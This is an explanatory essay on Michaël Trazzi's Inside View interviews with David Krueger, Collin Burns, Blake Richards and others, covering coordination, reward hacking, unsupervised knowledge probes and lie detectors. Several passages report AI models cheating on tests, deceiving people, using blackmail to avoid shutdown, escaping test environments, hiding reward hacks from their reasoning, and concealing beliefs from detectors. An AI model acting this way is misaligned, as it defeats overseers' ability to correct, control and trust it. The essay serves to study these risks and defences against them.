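# Michaël Trazzi's Inside View interviews with David Krueger, Alan Chan and other academic alignment researchers

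## What is The Inside View, and how did Trazzi question academic researchers?

The Inside View is a podcast of long interviews about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Michaël Trazzi hosts, records and edits it. Many of the conversations concern alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Trazzi's guests between 2022 and 2024 included university researchers such as David Krueger of Cambridge and Alan Chan of Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal.

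The podcast's name comes from forecasting. An inside view is a prediction reasoned out from the details of a problem, while an outside view starts from the record of similar past cases. For example, a builder could predict when a house will be ready by adding up the days each job will take, which is an inside view, or by looking up how long the last twenty houses took, which is an outside view. Trazzi quotes a similar definition on the podcast's website and says the goal is a place where people discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI. He therefore wants guests to explain their reasoning as well as their conclusions.

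The conversation with Krueger lasts two hours and 45 minutes, according to Trazzi's episode list in *The Inside View*. Few people will listen to all of that, so Trazzi publishes transcripts with a clickable outline. He invites readers to jump to any sub-topic at the top of *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, and does the same on the page for *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a three-hour talk with a cognitive scientist. For some episodes he also posts a few long quotations on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and on the EA Forum, which belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Each quotation in *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* links to its place in the transcript. Trazzi (2023) posted the same highlights on LessWrong, in *David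 Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*, on 7 January, the day the episode came out.

In *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*, a request for up to $40,000 on a crowdfunding site, Trazzi reported that he was the only person on The Inside View's team and had made 49 videos and podcasts in 2023. Most episodes drew 500 to 1,000 plays, counting downloads and listens of more than a minute. Sixteen subscribers gave a total of about $100 a month. Austin Chen, who gave a token sum, liked the guests but worried about the low view counts and wanted more evidence that the videos helped anyone. One listener, Cameron Holmes, had offered some, writing that the podcast had been an outsider's way into the subject. Trazzi later joined protests against the race to build AI and sought money to finish a video about a hunger strike at Google DeepMind.

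### The academic guests

Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge with seven doctoral students when his episode appeared in January 2023. He talked about alignment research in universities and about coordination, in which developers and states agree not to build or deploy certain systems and keep to that agreement. He thought coordination was necessary because he was pessimistic about solving alignment by technical means. Collin Burns, a second-year doctoral student at Berkeley who had broken the Rubik's Cube world record in 2015, appeared ten days later to discuss how to recover what a language model knows without relying on people to label the right answers. Alan Chan, a doctoral student at Mila, appeared in May 2023 with Max Kaufmann to discuss model evaluations ("evals"), which test what a model can do or tends to do. Owain Evans, a research associate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible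 AI who had begun to lead a new safety group, appeared in August 2024. He discussed situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. The Cognitive Revolution podcast rebroadcast the whole Evans interview as *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*.

Trazzi also spoke to David Bau, an assistant professor who edits facts inside language models. He interviewed Erik Jones and Alexander Pan, both at Berkeley, about automated searches for bad outputs and a benchmark of ethical behaviour. He spoke to Tony Wang of MIT about beating superhuman Go programs, and to Irina Rish of the Université de Montréal about scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data.

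Burns, Chan, Jones, Pan and Wang were all still students. Trazzi's episode notes for *The Inside View* also show that his academic guests were closely connected. Burns, Jones and Pan worked with the same Berkeley professor, Jacob Steinhardt. Chan had worked with Krueger, who did his doctorate at Mila, and Kaufmann was Evans's research assistant. Chan also conducted one of the podcast's interviews. Agreement among these guests therefore counts for less than agreement among strangers would. They also don't represent the podcast as a whole, since many other guests worked at companies (Victoria Krakovna and Neel Nanda at DeepMind, Evan Hubinger at Anthropic) or at non-profits such as Palisade Research.

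### How Trazzi questions a guest

Trazzi often begins with a simple request. In an early interview with Hubinger, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he spelled out the institute's name for viewers and asked Hubinger to say briefly how long he had been there and what he did. Within the first minute or so, Hubinger had defined his subject, inner alignment, as the problem of how to make trained models pursue the objectives their developers train them on.

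Dates and probabilities usually come up later. The Burns episode has chapters on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026 and on automating AI research within five years. Krakovna's episode has one on the probability of dying before 2100 because of unaligned AI. Trazzi worded the chapter titles, and they show only that a subject came up. "Alignment Is A Public Good, Coordination Is Difficult", from the Chan and Kaufmann episode, reads like an opinion, but only the transcript would show whose it is.

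Trazzi also asks guests questions that he collects from listeners on Twitter. He put six of them to Bau in a 24-minute episode. Most were technical. One listener asked about the trade-offs in studying the largest models, and another asked whether there are cleaner designs than the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Another asked where the Eiffel Tower is, a reference to Bau's best-known paper, which describes a way to alter a model's weights so that it places the tower in Rome.

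Trazzi sometimes sought out disagreement. At Mila he recorded a series under the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", inviting people to change his mind. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the slogan was that existential risk from AI exceeds 10%. Breandan Considine, a doctoral student at McGill University, talked with him at Mila for two hours. In the episode notes, Trazzi says that he disagrees with many of Considine's assumptions, and that he invited him because people with different inside views should be able to talk to each other and coordinate better.

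### Blake Richards, a sceptic

The fullest example is the 2022 interview with Blake Richards, then an assistant professor at McGill and a core member of Mila, who studies both machine learning and how the brain learns. Richards was not really concerned about existential risk. When Trazzi posted the highlights, he said he wanted to understand exactly which arguments researchers outside the alignment field accept, and to find the points that might convince them the risk was worth thinking about.

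Much of the conversation was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever intellectual work a person can. Trazzi began with the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that nothing could be truly general across all domains. Richards agreed and cited the "no free lunch" theorem. If any two learning algorithms are compared over every possible task, each will beat the other about equally often, so no algorithm can be best at everything. He acknowledged that most possible tasks are bizarre ones that nobody wants done, and that for the useful ones he had only an intuition, not a proof. He accepted that an AI could be as general as a human being, perhaps more so, but he ruled out a single system that would fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about the family.

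Trazzi asked whether Richards meant that there would be separate systems for those jobs, and Richards said yes. Trazzi then asked simply, "Why do you think that?" In reply, Richards turned from the theorem to his evidence. He said large language models transfer very well to other language tasks, but nobody had shown them transferring to just anything. He pointed to Gato, a single DeepMind network that plays video games, captions images and controls a robot arm, and said its results still showed better transfer from training within a domain than from training across all of them. One LessWrong reader checked the Gato paper and found the same pattern, but hesitated to conclude much from it, since for a fixed amount of training more relevant data will nearly always help more.

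Specialisation was also why Richards did not fear a runaway, in which an AI good at writing AI builds a better successor, and so on until the result is far beyond human control. He expected the improvement to stay within programming. A coding system might produce a better one, but that would be just "an AI that's good at writing code". He also thought a system would have to know how to manipulate people to escape human control, and that skill at programming would not give it that ability.

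Richards also said that if models kept growing, with no change in their architecture or in how developers feed them data, and "you couldn't find weird behaviors, no matter how hard you tried", he would concede that perhaps scale is all you need.

### What readers made of it

The highlights are useful for finding one's way into an interview, but they are a poor basis for judging a guest. On LessWrong, one reader called Richards's argument against AGI "disappointingly stupid", because humans are general enough to be dangerous regardless of any theorem about all possible tasks. Another reader then supplied a passage missing from the highlights, in which Richards grants that human-level generality is possible. Trazzi said it was unfortunate that he had taken quotations out of context, and he then posted the whole exchange. On the EA Forum, readers took a remark about long-term credit assignment,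 the problem of connecting an action to a result that arrives a month later, as an argument that powerful AI is far off. Trazzi had to explain that Richards had mostly been describing his laboratory's research.

The most probing reply on the EA Forum came from a commenter who agreed with nearly everything in the highlights but could not see why it should make people less worried. The commenter argued that even if a better coding AI is better only at coding, growth can still feed on itself, because more ideas bring more output, which pays for more minds (human or artificial), which have more ideas. The case for risk also needs only that AI systems become much more capable than humanity, by whatever route. As for manipulation, a coding system could break into servers that nobody watches closely, run copies of itself there and let the copies plan.

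A different reader objected to Trazzi's stated purpose, writing that in an ideal world one would talk to sceptics partly because "you might learn they are right and we are wrong". Trazzi answered that such conversations had already shown him places where alignment arguments might be wrong or overconfident, though the aim of the post had been constructive dialogue. The objection was fair, because interviewers who ask what would change a guest's mind should also ask what would change their own.

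*Response to Blake Richards*, a long essay by a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, disputes the specialisation claim itself. It argues that although protein folding and traffic control require different skills, working out what kind of system would solve either problem, and then building it, takes much the same skill. With a computing cluster, the relevant literature and 30 years, the young mathematician John von Neumann might manage either. An AI as general as a competent person, if asked to fold a protein, would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program. If AlphaFold didn't exist, the AI would start reading and try to invent it. On this account, an AI that is good at making AI is the system least likely to stay narrow.

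Events have mostly gone against Richards here. In late 2026 a single general-purpose model writes software, proves new theorems, holds a conversation and carries out long research tasks, using specialised programs when it needs them, which is close to what the reply described. But Richards's claim that human decisions about data would never go away has held up. Developers got this breadth by training on very broad data, much of it carefully chosen, rather than by training on code and watching other skills appear. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts another podcast, long doubted runaway AI progress for a related reason, expecting shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to hold it back. After interviewing the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the 2026 episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel thought his guest had made a pretty good case that a very large speed-up was plausible, perhaps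 six years' worth of progress within a year of reaching AGI.

The test Richards set for himself has been hard to apply. Developers changed the architectures and the data, so nobody has run the experiment he described. Odd behaviour may also be a bad guide to danger, as several readers said at the time. Wang's paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gives the example of a program that can play Go better than any human and still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

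In 2023 Richards returned to the subject with Agüera y Arcas and two other co-authors. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible, and argues that it should not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The case no longer depends on specialisation. The four researchers suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI is better than people at almost any cognitive task, and ask how it could kill everyone. They say it would need either control of weapons of mass destruction or a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, so that it could do without us. Each step towards either would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. They add that attention is finite, and that talk of extinction draws it away from surveillance, biased systems and lost jobs.

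*Response to Blake Richards* had already answered the point about attention by arguing that the two dangers are separate questions, and that the real disagreement is whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to 10% or to zero. Richards and colleagues don't estimate that chance. Their checkpoints also work only if governments and companies are willing to stop when they reach one.

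## Why did Krueger say that technical alignment would not be enough?

Richards's checkpoints depend on people being willing to stop, and David Krueger doubted that competing developers would. In the highlights that Trazzi posted from the January 2023 episode, Krueger says he does not think alignment is a problem that can be solved. He expected researchers to do "better and better", but the bar for an existentially safe system seemed to him "really, really high", and he did not think they would reach it. So he called for coordination, which would take wide support in academia and beyond, because the people already convinced could not do it alone.

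Krueger was making a forecast and offered no proof that aligning a powerful system is impossible. His argument depends on how reliable the system has to be. A one-in-a-thousand failure rate is good for a spam filter, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is alarming. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who has written widely about AI risk, had similar doubts about the word "solve" in 2022. He expected a series of alignment problems, for systems with different capabilities, and no single moment when anyone could call the problem solved.

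Krueger also thought most of the risk came from safety-performance trade-offs in how companies develop and deploy their systems, where making a system safer makes it less capable, slower or more expensive. Many of his colleagues worried instead that the world invests too little in safety research. He did not expect the trade-offs to go away, however far research advanced.

### An illustration with two developers

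An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Developers A and B are about to release rival systems in a market worth $10 billion. Each can test its system for six months or release it at once. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one releases at once, it takes $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. A tested system is safe, but each untested one brings a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each developer $100 billion. Every untested release therefore costs each developer an average of $2 billion, whichever of them made it. The table shows each developer's expected payoff.

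| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | $5 billion each; no added risk | A gets nothing, B gets $6 billion; 2% risk |
| **A skips the tests** | A gets $6 billion, B gets nothing; 2% risk | $1 billion each; about 4% risk |

A gains $1 billion by skipping the tests, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both follow their own interest, each ends up with $1 billion when it could have had $5 billion.

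Now suppose that alignment research halves the danger of an untested release. If both developers still skip the tests, the risk of catastrophe falls from about 4% to about 2%. But the reward for skipping them rises from $1 billion to $2 billion, because doing so is now less dangerous for the developer that does it. An enforceable agreement with a $3 billion fine for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice for both.

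The example leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which neither developer would have to bear. It also assumes that untested systems sell well. If customers avoided unsafe products, developers would have a commercial reason to test.

### Why better alignment might not bring safety

In his December talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) explained why he did not expect the market to solve the problem. He described a "ditch of danger", in which partial progress on alignment can increase the danger. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it does not do what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, although it still makes mistakes and nobody knows quite how it works. Krueger imagined a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of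 killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average, but the developer bears only a tiny share of the risk. If developers released a million such systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

He also disliked the term "alignment tax", which many researchers use for the extra cost of making a system safe, because he thought it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Some researchers speak of a negative tax, since alignment can make a product better. Krueger objected that much of the cost is in assurance, or knowing that a system is safe, and that a system can behave well long before anyone has good reason to trust it.

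Human oversight was his main example of a trade-off that would persist. An organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI that feeds its results straight back into its own development could take milliseconds. Krueger used this comparison to counter a common argument against pausing, that unused computer chips would pile up and progress would leap ahead afterwards. He expected a far bigger leap when companies stopped waiting for people. His point weakens the claim that progress would stay gradual without a pause, though it does not show that a pause would be safe.

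Even perfect alignment would leave open the question of whom the system obeys. Krueger asked his audience to imagine that everyone woke up a thousand times smarter. Many would exploit flaws in laws and institutions that nobody is clever enough to exploit now, and the result might look a little like anarchy, though he allowed that norms might adapt if the change came smoothly. He then imagined that only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter, which would be an extreme concentration of power. An AI that obeys its users leads towards the anarchic outcome, while one that obeys its developer leads towards concentrated power.

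In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Krueger and four co-authors took this further in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it, even if every AI did what its owner asked. Economies and governments have served human needs partly because they depended on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Businesses that kept people in charge of decisions would lose out to faster ones that did not.

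Even if people with well-aligned AI advisers noticed what was happening and asked for help in preventing it, the advice would be of limited use unless companies and countries could act on it together. A company or country that held back alone would still fall behind.

### How quickly could a confined system learn?

Agreements take time to reach, so it matters how much warning people will have. Krueger told Trazzi about a kind of story common on LessWrong, in which a superintelligent system can communicate only through text, perhaps by answering one yes-or-no question a day. It notices tiny rounding errors in the hardware it runs on, works out from them what the outside world is like and plans its escape. Krueger's intuition was that this would not happen. He thought such stories assumed that the system could be as clever as the plot required, and he was not sure how many people fully believed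 them. But he wanted researchers to find out how much data a system needs before it can reconstruct the world, or at least narrow the possibilities to a set that includes the real one.

He still thought a sudden jump could happen another way. A system might already have many models of how the world could work and lack only the data to choose between them. One of his examples was a household robot that has never been outside the house. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it has 1,024 models of what is outside, all of which fit everything it has seen indoors. Another year in the house would not help it choose. But if it went for a walk, and each thing it saw ruled out half of the remaining models, ten observations would leave just one. Krueger said such a system might get out because it decided to explore, or because somebody made a mistake or released it, and that it could then become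 much more intelligent very quickly.

A developer who tested the robot indoors could therefore find it harmless shortly before it became dangerous. The example fits today's leading models less well, because training on an enormous range of text has already taught them a great deal about the world. Escape, however, has already happened. Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) covered AI companies' public statements that their models had got around the limits of tests and broken into other systems. Krueger said people should expect this, given how primitive the techniques for controlling AI are. The incidents show that confinement can fail, but they are not evidence of a sudden leap in learning.

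### Bringing academics in

Krueger thought that the existential safety community and machine-learning researchers did not understand or appreciate each other's views. This mattered to his argument because academics advise governments and train the students whom AI companies hire. An agreement not to build something is hard to reach if most experts in the field think the danger is imaginary.

Krueger wanted his own group at Cambridge to include people who belonged to both worlds. He found the word "agenda" grandiose and had not recruited students to carry one out. He looked for talented, pleasant people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, and planned to "just see what happens". In a March 2023 post called "Publish or Perish", he advised safety researchers to make their work legible to existing academic communities. Much of that work appeared only on forums, in a vocabulary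 that few outsiders knew. By December he was also urging them to learn from researchers in fairness and AI ethics, who knew more about governance.

Krueger's most visible success with academics came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors signed it, as did the heads of the leading AI companies. Evitable, the non-profit that Krueger later founded, credits him with initiating the statement. Richards and his co-authors rejected the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war that year. The signatories agreed that there was a danger, but did not commit to refrain from building anything. In his December talk, Krueger used climate change to show that agreement may not lead to action. He pointed out that scientists had agreed about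 it for roughly 40 years, and told his audience to "look at where we are".

### Could steady progress be enough?

The evidence that ordinary research can make AI safe has become stronger since 2023. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous in early 2025 because developers were making much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Some of the new models cheated on programming tests, deceived people or, in experiments, used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

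Anthropic measures the problem by having one AI try to lure another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. Leike calls this a very imperfect test but the best available. By this measure, the Claude models of September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those of May, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Anthropic used simple remedies, adding some training examples and prompts aimed at harmful behaviour by models working on their own, and the measured rate of that behaviour fell to essentially zero.

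The models might have behaved well only because they recognised a test. Leike's team investigated this by examining the model's internals. They also removed a set of training data that had made one model especially likely to suspect it was being tested. The finished model was less suspicious and behaved better. Leike concluded that awareness of testing had some effect but could not explain most of the progress.

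Under Leike's plan, developers would first build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, whose work people could still read and check. That AI would then work out how to align its successors, so people would not have to align a superintelligence directly. If this succeeds, Krueger was wrong about the standard alignment has to meet. And if a little extra training data is enough, some of the trade-offs he worried about are easy to resolve.

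But Leike also says that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can understand most of what today's models do. Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer. A reader commenting on the essay points out that human scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model could all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent researcher to catch it.

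The essay also contains some evidence for Krueger's view of human oversight. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts that researchers check for bad behaviour. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If safety researchers are that reluctant to work without AI, companies in a race will find it hard to keep people involved at every step.

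Krueger's comments on LessWrong suggest how he would answer Leike. He found it annoying when people cited AI systems' behaviour as evidence that they are more trustworthy than humans. When others discussed a model that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment, he wrote that the company had to show with very high confidence that the model had not copied itself elsewhere, whether or not they thought this unlikely. Good audit results do not provide that level of assurance.

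Other researchers are divided along similar lines. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt thought the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. Both figures are far above any level a regulator would accept for a nuclear reactor. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are better aligned, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Krueger had predicted that alignment would keep improving, so the recent progress does not refute him. Continued progress with systems whose work people cannot check would count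 heavily against him.

### From Cambridge to a campaign for a ban

In 2023 Krueger spent about six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He left in early 2024 and moved that year to the University of Montreal. He is also a core academic member of Mila. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that, since leaving the institute, Krueger has suggested that many of the methods in use are inadequate, calling them "silly". In 2025 he founded Evitable, which aims to persuade the public that AI "is not inevitable, it is a political choice". The organisation hoped to turn the 2026 US midterm elections into a kind of referendum on whether to continue developing the most advanced AI.

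His demands have also grown. In 2023 he wanted people to be able to rule out particular systems or lines of development, but *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years, and thought that extinction could be more likely than not. Other measures might reduce the risk, he wrote, "but not to an acceptable level", which is the same high bar he set in the 2023 interview.

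The climate comparison is a problem for this plan, since a ban on AI would need faster and stricter cooperation than governments have managed on emissions. Krueger replies in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* that people misjudge what is feasible because they reason as though the danger were not real, even when they believe it is. He thinks getting rid of advanced AI chips, though it sounds extreme, is clearly worth doing to avoid, for example, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. He also argues that stopping AI is easier than regulating it, because very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could watch those factories more easily than they could judge the safety of every new model.

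In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The developers in the example might do the same once they saw that they were both losing. Krueger told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that such calls were very welcome but did not go "far enough, fast enough". He wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, and Mattila reports that he looks to governments, above all those of the United States and China, to enforce such limits. But President Trump vehemently opposed even the action the companies wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

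## What research did Krueger, Burns and Evans discuss?

Krueger spoke to Trazzi in January 2023, years before his campaign for a ban. He had no grand agenda, and Trazzi wrote that Krueger tried to let his doctoral students drive their own research. Krueger said that machine-learning researchers at or above his level of seniority would often claim only to be pursuing "a few research directions". One of his was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure stands for. In 2022 he and three co-authors at Oxford, Mila and Cambridge gave the first formal definition of reward hacking.

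### When is it safe to optimise a stand-in?

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a system points for what it does, and training moves the system towards policies that earn more points. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a stand-in that is easier to measure, called a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

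They asked when a better proxy score could go with a worse true result. They call a true reward and a proxy "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

Here J is a policy's average total reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true score.

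Suppose a robot can clean three rooms, which are truly worth 1, 1 and 3 points, and the proxy leaves out the third room. A robot that cleans only the third room scores 0 on the proxy, although its work is worth 3. If training moves it to cleaning the first two rooms instead, the proxy score rises from 0 to 2 while the true value falls from 3 to 2, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair.

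If the third room were worth only 1 point, the same proxy would be safe as long as the robot always either cleaned a room or left it alone. Any change that raised the proxy score would gain at least one point in the first two rooms and lose at most one in the third. But the proxy is not safe if the robot can also act randomly. Suppose it switches from always cleaning only the third room to cleaning only the first room half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average proxy score rises from 0 to 0.5, while the true value falls from 1 to 0.5.

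Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. When a policy can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction, and the two rewards weight them differently, some small shift will raise one total and lower the other. The result still holds for only the policies that already do well, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because small shifts are still possible.

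Allowing only a finite list of policies helps. If at least two policies on the list really behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but still distinguishes between some of them. This guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but doesn't show how to find it.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy that training would never find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes solves climate change instead, which would score badly on the dishes. So a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Alexander Pan, another of Trazzi's guests, and his colleagues tested deliberately flawed proxies and found that they led to hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled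 setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

### Google's silent shortcuts

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, but it has since become a familiar problem in language models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides cases of reward hacking into two overlapping kinds: those where the scoring rule is wrong, and those where the rule is reasonable but a bug or gap in the environment lets the system get around the task.

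Penalising a model for cheating can lead it to hide the cheating if the penalty reaches its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures on this from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Over a small training run that was not part of any production model, words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not disclose rose from 11.2% to about 36.4%.

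If those features fairly reflect the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The penalty was itself a proxy meant to reduce cheating, and the model improved its score by writing less about cheating.

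Cheating may now be falling overall. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's run is a reason to judge such improvements by what models do rather than what they write.

### Burns and the search for what a model knows

Burns hoped to read a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, so that he wouldn't have to rely on the model's words at all.

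Burns told Trazzi that every alignment failure he found frightening involved an AI deceiving people. If a model were always honest, people could ask it whether it was about to do something dangerous. But he did not think human feedback could make future models honest. Human feedback works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Once models know much more than their evaluators, the evaluators will sometimes reward answers that only look true. A method that never used human judgements would have no obvious reason to fail at that point, so he looked for one.

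In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They added "Yes" to one copy of a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and "No" to another, and recorded the model's activations for each. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" copy, and did the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words would not dominate. They then trained a probe, a very small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true.

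The probe never sees a correct answer. It learns by making a loss, or penalty, as small as possible. If p₊ is the probability it gives to the "Yes" copy and p₋ the probability it gives to the "No" copy, the loss for one question is:

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term measures confidence and is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0. The table shows why the method needs both terms.

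| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe could have no loss by answering 0.5 to everything if there were no confidence term, or by calling every statement false if there were no consistency term. To get an answer, Burns and colleagues averaged p₊ and 1 − p₋, which gives 0.85 for the top row, a fairly confident yes. The bottom row gives the opposite answer and has the same loss. The method sorts statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is the true one, and in their tests they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

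Across ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. The gain over prompting was modest, but it was surprising that a probe trained without labels worked at all.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Of the results, this comes closest to what Burns was looking for, a case where the activations are a better guide than the output. However, it comes from a single model that was copying mistakes, not trying to deceive anyone.

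### Bananas, sheds and Alice

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that many properties besides truth pass Burns's test. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, by giving the "Yes" copy a probability of 1 and the "No" copy 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A perfect score is therefore not evidence that a probe has found knowledge.

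The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. To test this, the team, most of them at Google DeepMind, randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. The same thing happened with a more natural distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion of the film instead of whether the review was positive.

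In another test, Alice was an anti-capitalist who always gave wrong answers about companies. In a talk about the research, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Varma said that about half of the probes learned Alice's view. Nothing in the wording marked the answer she would give, and these probes had picked up the beliefs of a character the model was imitating.

Burns had foreseen part of this. He expected a future model to represent what people would say as well as what is true, but he thought such "truth-like" features would be few and that extra consistency checks could tell them apart. The experiments suggest he was too optimistic, since a model can represent the views of any character in its prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix aimed at other prominent features. However, most recent work trains probes on labelled examples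 of lies, an approach Burns wanted to avoid.

### Do lie detectors work now?

Burns also told Trazzi that when a misaligned model lied, its activations would show some trace of the lie. One reader objected that people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and that an AI might do the same. Researchers have since tested Burns's prediction much more thoroughly, with mixed results.

In 2025 one lie-detection probe appeared to catch at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. When they corrected it, the share of lies it caught fell to 73.2%. They tested four detectors on 31 models that were instructed or otherwise prompted to lie, and found that the detectors did better on more capable models. All three work at the UK's AI Security Institute,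 which Krueger helped set up under its earlier name.

They then trained 13 models to hide something. One model believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. The detectors that read activations or output probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the hidden beliefs, where 0.50 is guessing. They had scored above 0.80 on ordinary versions of the same models that were prompted to lie. A detector that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

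Researchers across the field have to test lie detectors on lies they already know about, and those may be easier to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) similarly reports that a detector separated lies told on instruction from honest answers almost perfectly, but often performed close to chance on lies that models told without instruction.

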